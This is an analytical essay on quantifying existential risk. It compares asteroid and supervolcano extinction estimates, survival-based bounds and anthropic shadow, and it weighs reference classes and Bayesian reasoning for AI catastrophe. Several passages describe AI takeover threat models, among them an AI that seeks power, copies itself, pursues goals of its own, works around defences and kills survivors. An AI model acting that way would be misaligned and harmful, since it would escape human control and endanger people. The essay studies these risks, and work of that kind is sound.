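The second factor, the chance that an event causes extinction if it happens, has no obvious lower limit but can't exceed 1. The risk of extinction from an event therefore can't be higher than the chance of the event itself. For asteroids above 1 km, that chance is about 1 in 130,000 this century if 40 are still undiscovered. Anyone who accepts a 10% risk from AI can therefore say that it is at least 13,000 times as high as the risk from these asteroids, without estimating how an impact would affect harvests.

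### How Ord reached 1 in a million

Ord's asteroid estimate uses the same two factors. *The Precipice* puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid above 1 km in the next century at about 1 in 120,000, given that astronomers have found 95% of them. Ord's final figure for existential catastrophe from an impact is 1 in 1,000,000. If all of that risk came from these asteroids, such an impact would have about a 12% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

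Ord estimates the extinction risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 per century. Since the chance of a magnitude 8 eruption is 1 in 170 per century, his estimate implies that such an eruption has about a 1.7% chance of causing extinction. Neither this percentage nor the 12% for asteroids was measured, and Ord tells readers not to take the numbers as completely objective. A reader who accepts all the astronomy but thinks the 12% should be 0.1% would put the asteroid risk at about 1 in 120 million per century.

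Other writers treat the frequency of impacts as if it were the chance of extinction. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives the annual chance of an "extinction-level" impact as 1 in 10 million, which is ten times Ord's rate. Calling the impact "extinction-level" assumes that, if it happened, the chance of extinction would be close to 1.

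### Baum on human consequences

Asteroid collision is probably the best-understood global catastrophic risk, but Baum (2018) argues in *Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* that it is not well understood, because so little is known about what people would do after an impact. Baum found that the asteroid literature concentrates on physical and environmental effects. For human consequences, most studies rely on a catastrophe threshold, a size above which an impact becomes a global disaster. Baum thinks this threshold is deeply uncertain and may not exist. Whether people could survive an impact of a given size might depend on conditions at the time, such as recent harvests and whether there is a war.

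Some possible consequences are missing from the literature. Every few years or decades, a small asteroid explodes in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear weapon. Baum counts seven such explosions between 1990 and 2018 that prompted some kind of military reaction. If a country mistook one for an attack and retaliated, an asteroid far too small to darken the sky could start a nuclear war.

These explosions are common, so even a tiny chance of each one leading to extinction would matter. Suppose one happens every ten years and each has a one in a million chance of causing human extinction through nuclear war. The risk per century would be 1 in 100,000, ten times Ord's figure for all asteroids and comets. The one in a million figure is invented, and someone could reasonably count the result as a risk from nuclear war instead. But the example shows that the upper limit from 1 km asteroids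 covers only deaths that 1 km asteroids cause.

Baum concludes that governments should do more about asteroids, and proposes size thresholds of 100 m for concern about global environmental effects and 1 m for concern about accidental nuclear war. These are cautious thresholds for policy, and Baum does not claim that a 100 m asteroid would probably cause a global disaster. Uncertainty about the consequences could equally mean that the true risk is lower than Ord's estimate. The case for acting on the higher possibility is that underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it.

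### A bound from 200,000 years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid the second factor by asking how high the total natural risk could be, given that humans are still here. That total includes every natural hazard, even any that nobody has discovered.

Suppose humanity faces the same extinction rate *μ* every year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

P(survival) = e^(−*μt*)

If the rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the odds against lasting 200,000 years would be hundreds of millions to one. To find the highest believable rate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues choose how lucky a survival they are willing to accept and solve for *μ*. If they rule out only rates that would make survival a one in a million event:

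*μ* = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 13.8 / 200,000 = 0.000069

That is about 1 in 14,000 a year. Ruling out every rate that would put the chance of survival below 1 in 10 gives a tighter bound, but one that we can be less confident in. A longer track record tightens both bounds.

| Track record | Bound if survival was at least a 1 in 10 event | Bound if it was at least a 1 in 1,000,000 event |
|---|---|---|
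| 200,000 years, modern humans | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| 315,000 years, older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years, split from Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 2 million years, origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The one-in-a-million figure is the chance of surviving this long if the rate were 1 in 14,000. It is not the chance that the rate is higher, which also depends on how plausible higher rates seemed beforehand. But only someone who started out extremely confident in a high rate would still believe in one after evidence this strong.

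These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The bound of 1 in 14,000 a year allows a natural risk of up to 1 in 140 per century, so by itself it is too loose to support Ord's total of 1 in 10,000. The tightest bound in the table, 1 in 870,000 a year, is about 1 in 8,700 per century, close to Ord's figure, but it requires counting earlier species of *Homo* as part of humanity's record.

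The bound also limits the missing factor for eruptions. If magnitude 8 eruptions come every 17,000 years and natural extinction has a rate below 1 in 87,000, the average eruption can have at most a 20% chance of causing extinction. With the 1 in 870,000 bound, the limit is 2%. (Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that the eruption frequency exceeds their 1 in 14,000 bound, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly below it.)

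### Anthropic shadow

Our survival is unusual evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be here to observe the alternative. If a million planets produced species like ours and all but ten of those species died out early, scientists on the ten remaining planets would each find a long history of survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing, since such events can't appear in any observer's past, however common they are.

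Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply by modelling the delay between the first humans and the first people able to study their own history. In the simplest version, that ability has the same chance of developing each year. Suppose it would typically take a million years, while extinction typically comes after 1,000. Nearly every such species dies out before it can study anything. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because species that take much longer usually die out first. Their scientists would see a history much shorter than our 200,000 years, so ours would still be strong evidence against a high extinction rate. However long the ability takes to develop, this model raises the 1 in 14,000 bound only to about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 53,000.

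The reply fails if observers can't arrive early. If scientists always take 195,000 years to appear, they will always find that their species has survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 of our 200,000 years are evidence about the risk of extinction. The bound then weakens from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 2,200.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timetable was hardly fixed. This evidence is indirect, because people who made early art were still far from being able to date fossils, but the objection holds only if early science was almost impossible, not merely unlikely.

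The survival of other species provides a check that depends less on the fact that humans happened to survive. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. This evidence can't establish how likely a catastrophe that kills all mammals is, because if one had happened, humans wouldn't be here to study the fossils.

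The anthropic shadow matters less for asteroids than for eruptions. Volcanologists infer the rate of eruptions from the Earth's past, which had to be survivable for us to be here, whereas astronomers count the asteroids in the sky now. Near misses also help, because they leave observers alive to record them.

### Hazards our ancestors never faced

The survival bound assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. Baum accepts that asteroids and volcanoes have hardly changed in 200,000 years, but argues that the people they threaten have changed completely. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or global supply chains. A solar storm as large as the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have barely affected them, but today it could cause trillions of dollars in damage.

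Baum's point is strongest for the collapse of civilisation. Humans might have survived many impacts that would bring down a modern economy, so their survival is not evidence that such an economy would withstand one. Civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. The bound may therefore hold for extinction but be of little use for estimating the risk of existential catastrophe in Ord's wider sense, which includes a collapse with no recovery. How much this matters depends on whether survivors would rebuild. Ord thinks they very probably would, and Baum is less optimistic.

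The bound on extinction risk remains useful even where modern life makes a natural hazard worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider someone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. That person has to explain how modern conditions made the risk at least 14 times higher than it was for our ancestors, or 870 times higher on the tightest bound. Modern conditions have also reduced some dangers, because people now live in more places and can look for asteroids.

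People 100,000 years ago faced no risk from nuclear weapons or advanced AI, so their survival can't be used to estimate the risk from an entirely new hazard. The same formula works for a ten-year-old technology, but surviving ten years rules out only annual risks above about 21%, even by the weaker 1 in 10 standard. Hubinger's 10% over a decade averages about 1% a year, so the survival record provides no evidence for or against it.

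A short record can also make a new technology look dangerous for no good reason. Baum describes a rule that estimates the yearly chance of something that has never happened as 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years without it. For natural extinction over 200,000 years, that gives 1 in 600,000. For nuclear weapons, which had existed for 77 years when Baum wrote, it gives about 1 in 230. But the rule would give the same 1 in 230 for the microwave oven, also invented in 1945, because it depends only on the length of the record.

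Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this relies far more on speculation. Their main example uses President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. The 0.1% is an assumption about how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction, and nobody can measure the equivalent probability for asteroid impacts.

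### Beard, Rowe and Fox, and Baum's reply

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed dozens of published probabilities and rated the ten methods behind them. They rated extrapolation from past events, the usual method for volcanoes, low for rigour and for its handling of uncertainty, because historical data leave researchers a lot of room for choice. For example, two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. An individual's opinion was rated slightly higher than extrapolation for rigour, but very low for its handling of uncertainty.

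Beard and colleagues gave the best ratings to adapting large scientific models, such as those that astronomers use for near-Earth objects, but nobody had such a model for AI. About 45% of the sources in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

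Beard and colleagues say they examine only how likely a hazard is, not how severe it would be. Baum's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2020) objects to separating the two. An existential catastrophe is by definition an event above some level of severity, which Beard and colleagues set at the collapse of civilisation. Its probability therefore already includes the chance that an eruption or a war gets that bad. Most of the studies they reviewed never estimated that chance, so in Baum's view they did not quantify existential catastrophe. Baum's objection seems right, and it applies to any comparison of the frequency of 1 km asteroid impacts with the probability of extinction from AI.

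Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a reply to Baum, accepts that trade-off but argues that researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. Baum questions whether every risk needs a number, since a measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk.

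## Choosing a reference class for AI

A benchmark such as the asteroid rate provides a scale for judging the risk from AI, but not an estimate of that risk. Estimating it from past cases requires a reference class, which is a set of cases that AI plausibly belongs with. The base rate is the share of those cases that ended in disaster. The reference class is obvious for a newly found asteroid, but AI has several candidates, and their base rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

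### One case, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. A single event fits into many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". A passenger nervous about tomorrow's flight could count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of one model, or among one airline's flights over the past ten years. Each count could be accurate and still give a different rate. The narrower classes resemble tomorrow's flight more closely but contain fewer flights, and the narrowest contains only tomorrow's flight.

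When two classes conflict, Reichenbach advised collecting data on cases that belong to both. That works for aircraft, but if one person classes AI with dangerous inventions and another classes it with newly evolved intelligent species, AI is the only member of both classes.

It is hard to choose a reference class for AI by looking for the one that takes account of all the relevant evidence, because deciding which evidence is relevant seems to require the probabilities that the class was supposed to provide. Hájek (2023) makes this point in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, though he finds the rule intuitive. For instance, people who disagree about the risk from AI disagree partly about whether it matters that an AI system can pursue goals.

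*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that it isn't really a problem when two reference classes give different probabilities for the same event. According to the paper, people construct probabilities with models, so the two classes are just two models, and the event has no single true probability that either could miss. That may well settle the metaphysics, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which probability to act on.

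### Freitas-Groff's five classes

Forecasters still have a practical reason to look for a reference class. In 1993 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo compared predicting a project's outcome from its details (the inside view) with predicting it from the record of similar projects (the outside view). They judged the outside view much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

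Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find such starting points for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally more capable than people. The table gives the chance of extinction over fifty years implied by each of five reference classes. Each class contains several estimates, which Freitas-Groff weighted by judgement and combined using both an arithmetic and a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average and depends mostly on the largest values, while small values affect the geometric mean far more.

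| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI incidents to date | 0 | 0.52% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

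(For AI incidents, Freitas-Groff's summary gives a highest value of 0.104%, but that is the ten-year figure. The yearly rate behind it comes to 0.52% over fifty years.)

Someone who puts AI with asteroids and similar threats therefore starts from about 0.005%, and someone who puts it with newly capable species starts from about 7%, which is 1,240 times as high. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight and known threats the next most. Depending on how one interprets and combines the classes, the prior for extinction by 2070 falls anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of roughly 0.03% to 4%. (The fifty years in the calculations start when superhuman AI arrives, so "by 2070" fits only if that happens very soon.)

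Freitas-Groff concludes that base rates justify concern about AI but mostly do not support a probability of doom above 50%. The exercise also covers takeover, meaning the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI would control. These estimates range from 5% to 60%, with means of 16% to 26%, and draw on comparisons such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the world's assets that corporations own. Because people might benefit from takeover, these figures are not estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe.

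#### What goes into the species class

The species class formalises the familiar argument that superhuman AI might do to humans what humans did to other animals. About half of the world's megafauna, the very large animals, died out soon after people arrived, so the base rate is 50% if humans are the only member of the class. But there are eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average is 6.25% over all eight and 0.11% over about 450 species of primate. The base rate therefore depends on how many of our relatives count as newly capable species.

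The base rate also depends on which species are counted. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt reviews the same extinctions and finds that large mammals suffered most, and that losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans. A base rate for megafauna therefore describes the worst-hit group, but only a few per cent of all species have gone extinct over the past 500 years.

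The estimate also depends on how fast AI is assumed to act. The megafauna took tens of thousands of years to disappear. If AI worked at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years, and the human cases would contribute about zero to the estimate. Freitas-Groff also considers a conversion based on computation, in which fifty years of AI could match all the computation human brains have done so far. The 7% depends on giving that conversion substantial weight, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that computation is the right measure of time for extinctions.

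#### What goes into the other classes

Asteroids are only one part of the class of known threats, which also includes supernovae, nuclear war and nanotechnology. If all entries are weighted equally, bioterrorism accounts for about three-fifths of the total risk. The bioterrorism estimate is an extrapolation from the death tolls of past attacks to an attack that kills 8 billion people. Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone is 1 in a million per century, or 0.00005% over fifty years, about a hundredth of the class mean.

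The asteroid entry also seems to contain a mistake. Freitas-Groff gives the long-run chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km wide as 1 in 1.5 million a year. That would make such impacts about 20 times as common as impacts by asteroids over 5 km wide, which astronomers expect once every 33 million years. The figure looks like a chance per century entered in a column of yearly chances. Correcting it would hardly change the mean, because bioterrorism dominates the mean.

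For product defects, the highest estimate is nearly three billion times the lowest, mostly because the estimates count different things as defects. The highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. The lowest is the share of meat recalled, multiplied by a one in a million chance that recalled meat kills someone. A recall is much milder than extinction, but Freitas-Groff keeps the high figures because on some views any serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone, though that is the very claim in dispute.

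The class of AI incidents has the opposite weakness, because it contains real AI systems but very few deaths. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls and extended them to 8 billion deaths. A bell curve gives a zero chance of extinction, and a curve that allows for extreme events gives about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and Freitas-Groff calls this class uninformative about extinction. The incidents also come from systems that were current in 2023 or earlier.

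### No extinctions in *n* inventions

Inventions look like the most natural class for AI, and readers can check the calculation by hand. People have invented many things that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared, and none has caused human extinction. That gives a base rate of 0 out of *n*, but a short run of inventions without an extinction can't show that the next one carries no risk. Freitas-Groff therefore starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate before counting anything.

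The prior is a beta distribution, which spreads belief over all rates between 0 and 1. Its two parameters work like imaginary past cases. Beta(0.5, 0.5) amounts to starting with half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* real inventions without an extinction, it becomes Beta(0.5, *n* + 0.5), and the expected rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

expected rate = 0.5 / (0.5 + *n* + 0.5) = 0.5 / (*n* + 1)

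With 7 inventions this gives 6.25%, and with 81 it gives 0.61%. Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest estimates use roughly these counts. The larger count covers individual inventions for which Freitas-Groff could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe. The smaller one comes from taking the share of today's emerging technologies that have a plausible extinction story and applying it to past technologies. Grouping similar inventions gives about 9 categories and a rate of 5%. All three estimates draw on the same history, in which no invention caused such a catastrophe, and the tenfold difference comes from deciding what counts as a threatening invention.

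The prior matters at least as much. Before any inventions are counted, Beta(0.5, 0.5) has an expected rate of 50%. That implies half of all threatening inventions would wipe out humanity, which hardly anyone believes. The table shows the results for other priors.

| Prior | Expected rate before any invention | After 7 without extinction | After 81 without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 11.1% | 1.2% |
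| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 6.25% | 0.61% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 1.25% | 0.12% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.125% | 0.012% |

The answers range from 0.012% to 11.1%, a factor of about 900, even though no historical fact is in dispute. Freitas-Groff makes a similar point. He calls the results naive and suggests they may be an upper limit because they ignore everything else we know, such as humanity's long survival.

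The method behind the survival bound needs no prior, and it shows that the record rules out little. If each invention has a chance *r* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* inventions is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 1% gives *r* = 48% for 7 inventions and 5.5% for 81. So surviving seven inventions would be very surprising only if about half of such inventions were fatal. The anthropic shadow may weaken even that evidence.

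### Catastrophes that left survivors

The anthropic shadow does not distort the record of smaller disasters. Steinhardt collected historical events that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade and found 11 since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is about 0.2% a year. Over the 78 years that the XPT's forecasts covered, 0.2% a year adds up to about 14%, close to the 12% chance that the tournament's experts gave an AI catastrophe. This gives the experts' forecast little support, because Steinhardt's events were all wars, famines and epidemics, and their rate is a starting point for estimating the risk of catastrophe from any cause, not AI in particular.

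The pattern can't be extended to extinction either. Steinhardt finds that the rate of events is inversely proportional to the share of people they kill, so events that kill ten times as many people happen a tenth as often. Steinhardt does not extend that rule to 100%, but doing so gives extinction a rate of 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. If that rate had always applied, it would be nearly three times the loosest upper limit implied by humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

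Steinhardt, who works on AI, asks what the members of the class have in common. By his count, no new technology has killed 1% of humanity within a decade. The recurring causes of human catastrophes and animal extinctions are large natural events, well-adapted organisms that copy themselves, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. He thinks AI has features of the last two, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly and learn to coordinate, and may seek power.

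The extinction record also gives a reason for doubt, since most predators and diseases do not wipe out their victims. A predator that runs out of prey starves, and a disease that kills its hosts can't spread. Extinction usually requires a newcomer that the victims have not adapted to and that can reproduce without them. AI systems are new, but for now they need people to make chips and run power stations. Anyone who expects that dependence to last has a reason to class AI with ordinary predators. But if AI comes to run its own factories, the humans who killed off the megafauna may be a closer match.

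### Why natural hazards are a poor class for AI

Asteroids arrive at a steady yearly rate, but superhuman AI would arrive once, so Freitas-Groff also measures known threats by the chance that each dangerous event, such as a biological attack, causes extinction. The mean is 0.12% per event, more than 20 times what the yearly measure gives over fifty years. Freitas-Groff recommends the per-event measure to people who think most of the danger from AI would come early.

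Counted per event, asteroids can look as dangerous as AI. Ord's figures imply that an impact by an asteroid more than 1 km across has a 12% chance of causing permanent ruin, slightly higher than Ord's 10% for AI. If advanced AI is certain to arrive this century, its arrival is about as dangerous as such an impact on these numbers. Nearly all of the 100,000-fold gap between the two risks in Ord's table then comes from the impact's 1 in 120,000 chance of happening. A forecaster who bases an AI estimate on the yearly asteroid rate is in effect assuming that AI is as unlikely to arrive as the asteroid.

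The measure per event also depends on the choice of reference class, which is Reichenbach's problem again. The 12% chance of extinction per impact is for asteroids larger than 1 km. For all asteroids larger than 10 m, it would be almost zero. Nobody knows which size of asteroid corresponds to which level of AI, or whether the question makes sense.

AI also differs from natural hazards in how much it depends on human decisions. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people think of it, but companies decide which AI systems to build, and governments can restrict them. This could make AI safer than an unguided hazard if developers test their systems and fix the problems they find, or more dangerous if competition pushes them to skip the tests. Either way, people's responses to risk estimates can change how often disasters happen, and that change can't be predicted from past frequencies.

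An AI system may also act on goals of its own. Freitas-Groff considers this the best explanation of why human-made risks might far exceed natural ones. It is difficult to kill every last person by accident, but a system that was trying to do so, or that wanted people out of its way, could look for the survivors. It could also find ways around defences, whereas an asteroid won't change course again after a government deflects it.

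This suggests that the base rate for natural hazards is too low for AI, and Freitas-Groff leans towards this view. But asteroids and supernovae belong to the class because scientists have worked out how they could kill everyone. The argument that AI could do so is more speculative, and most speculative threats presumably turn out to be less serious than they first seemed. A sceptic could therefore accept that having goals makes AI different in kind from natural hazards and still think that 0.005% is too high.

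### Whether AI has a reference class at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) think the search for a reference class is hopeless. They place events on a spectrum by how well past cases predict them. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict from past cases. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit would have been.

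They dismiss classes such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents, because none of these is evidence about whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This is their best point. The chance of extinction from AI combines the chances that someone builds such a system, that people lose control of it, and that everyone dies as a result. The megafauna extinctions might help estimate the last of these, but not the first, which the species class avoids estimating by assuming that the new species has already arrived.

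*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds no precedents or close analogies for AI doom, so it asks what level of risk would be tolerable instead of trying to derive the actual level from history.

But Narayanan and Kapoor qualify their claim that AI has no reference class, adding that the lack of one is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, AI has reference classes, but bad ones, and the practical question is how bad they are. Freitas-Groff's results give a rough answer, since the prior spans a factor of nearly 1,700, compared with the insurer's 20%. That range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower conclusion that governments can't justify a costly policy to its opponents by citing a base rate for AI extinction. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they accept that past disasters and inventions can offer insights that aren't numerical.

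Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class and that people have to reason about them anyway. Her example is nuclear escalation, where the record contains one wartime use of nuclear weapons and several close calls. The nuclear policy expert James Acton compared forecasting from that record to predicting the 2024 American presidential election from only the elections before 1804. He still recommends trying, because the attempt forces people to say what would raise or lower the risk, such as a Ukrainian effort to retake Crimea.

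In another of Hickman's examples, one person puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, and now raises their estimate of existential risk to 1 in 1,000. The second had given it an 80% chance, and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change reveals what each person had expected.

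The first person's numbers are inconsistent, though. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 risk if it happens, is 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. Hickman also calls the change tenfold, but it is a thousandfold. A starting estimate of 1 in 10,000 would fix both errors. If anything, these errors help Hickman's case, because nobody could have found them if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

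Hickman shows that probabilities can be useful without a reference class, for communicating and for catching contradictions. She doesn't show that any of them is accurate, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor deny. She values the exact spread of doom estimates less than the warning signs that forecasters identify while making them. Both sides could agree that a base rate for AI extinction is too weak to settle a policy, but disagree about whether adjusting it for other reasons makes the estimate any better.

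### Reference classes and analogies

Base rates appeal partly because forecasters who use them have a good record. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that people claim the same credibility for other methods by calling them "the outside view." The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, but he noticed people using it for extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias by gut feeling, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method instead.

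One person told Kokotajlo that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen it happen. Kokotajlo thinks this is exactly backwards, since reference classes work best when there are many past cases. The remark is more defensible if it means that detailed predictions about AGI are even less reliable than crude comparisons. But read that way, it supports being very unsure and gives no reason to trust whichever base rate the speaker then quotes.

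Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on a few cases and looser similarities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggested in reply that a comparison is only an analogy if the new case is less like the members of the class than they are like one another. An undiscovered 1 km asteroid easily passes this test. AI fails it when the class is the great apes, which resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a computer program. AI arguably passes when the class is inventions, but only because inventions, from gunpowder to gene editing, vary so much that almost anything would fit, which also makes the class of little use for predicting its next member.

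By this standard, most of Freitas-Groff's reference classes are analogies with numbers attached. They can still be useful, and Freitas-Groff presents them as a place to start. But the success of base rates in ordinary forecasting, where people draw on many similar cases, is weak evidence that they will work for AI.

### Testing a proposed class

Critics say that choosing a reference class is likely to turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks a class that supports its view and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not fatal, because some classes are more plausible than others and because the exchange shows what a person has to believe to get a high or low estimate of the risk. The more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be about AI.

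Choosing a reference class is fairer if the forecaster writes down the rule for membership before looking at the results, in words that somebody else could apply. "Threatening inventions" is too vague, since Freitas-Groff alone got counts from about 7 to 81. "Inventions whose developers checked beforehand whether they might end humanity" is stricter. The atomic bomb would qualify because Bethe calculated whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and a historian with no opinion about AI could look for other cases. The rule should also specify the outcome and the period, so that a car recall isn't counted as the same outcome as an extinction.

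Forecasters can also report several reference classes, including at least one that they find unwelcome. Someone who thinks AI is harmless should have to explain why the extinction of the megafauna is a poor comparison, and someone who expects doom should have to explain why so many feared inventions never caused the harm people predicted.

The spread should then appear next to any average, because the average hides it and depends on the method. For known threats and species alone, the arithmetic average of the class means is 3.3% and the geometric average is about 0.2%. It also helps to leave out one class at a time to see how much each affects the average. Leaving out known threats raises the geometric average of the five class means from about 0.5% to 1.4%. It raises the arithmetic average only from 2.6% to 3.2%, so a reader who saw just that average could hardly tell whether known threats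 such as asteroids were included.

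## What evidence can and cannot settle about AI risk

Anyone who trusted the telescope data on the asteroid 2024 YR4 had to accept that it would miss the Earth, however worried they had been when the estimated chance of impact was 3.1%. People who can see the same AI technology have reached no such agreement about its risk. LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction, while the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that in some circles a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is "not an extreme position".

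### The theory behind asteroid estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference between asteroid and AI risk estimates to physics. People have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and scientists can model how frequency falls as impact energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. They can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, using data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions about how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Anyone who rejects the result has to say which measurement or part of the physics is wrong, and other people can check.

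Astronomers have found most asteroids above 1 km, so they can count them instead of extrapolating. Estimates of the risk from super-eruptions depend more on extrapolation. Observers agree much less about whether a large asteroid impact would end humanity than about how often one happens. But the impact rate puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from impacts, and nobody has measured anything that puts a similar limit on the risk from AI.

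The main unknowns about AI risk are future technology and how people will govern it. No known law connects a chatbot's small mistakes to losing control of a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss predictions of how much computation human-level AI will need, which assume it will need about as much as a human brain. They consider this assumption far shakier than those in asteroid models. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when such AI becomes possible, not whether people could control it.

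### Two observers and the same evidence

Even without a theory, people who disagree about a probability can come to agree by seeing enough of the same evidence, as two gamblers with different hunches about a coin do after watching enough flips. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that this won't happen with AI. It defines a canonical probability as one that stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, even though no human has seen one, because routine observations bear directly on it.

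The argument that AI risk is different starts from Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what a person believed before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one model is true, divided by its probability if a rival model is true.

A sceptic might give a 1% chance to a "doomed" model, in which advanced AI eventually kills everyone, while a pessimist gives it 50%. Both give the rest to a "safe" model, so their odds on doom are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. If they see a test result that is ten times as likely in the doomed model as in the safe one, the sceptic's odds rise to 10 to 99, a probability of 9.2%, and the pessimist's rise to 10 to 1, or 91%.

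A quiet year, one without an AI disaster, is only weak evidence against the doomed model. Suppose that in this model a disaster is very unlikely until AI is far more capable, so a quiet year now has a probability of 99.9%, compared with 100% in the safe model. Ten quiet years would then multiply the odds of the doomed model against the safe one by 0.999^10, or about 0.99.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Sceptic | Pessimist |
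|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Three independent results pointing to doom | 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Three independent results pointing to safety | 0.001 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Ten quiet years | 0.99 | 0.99% | 49.7% |

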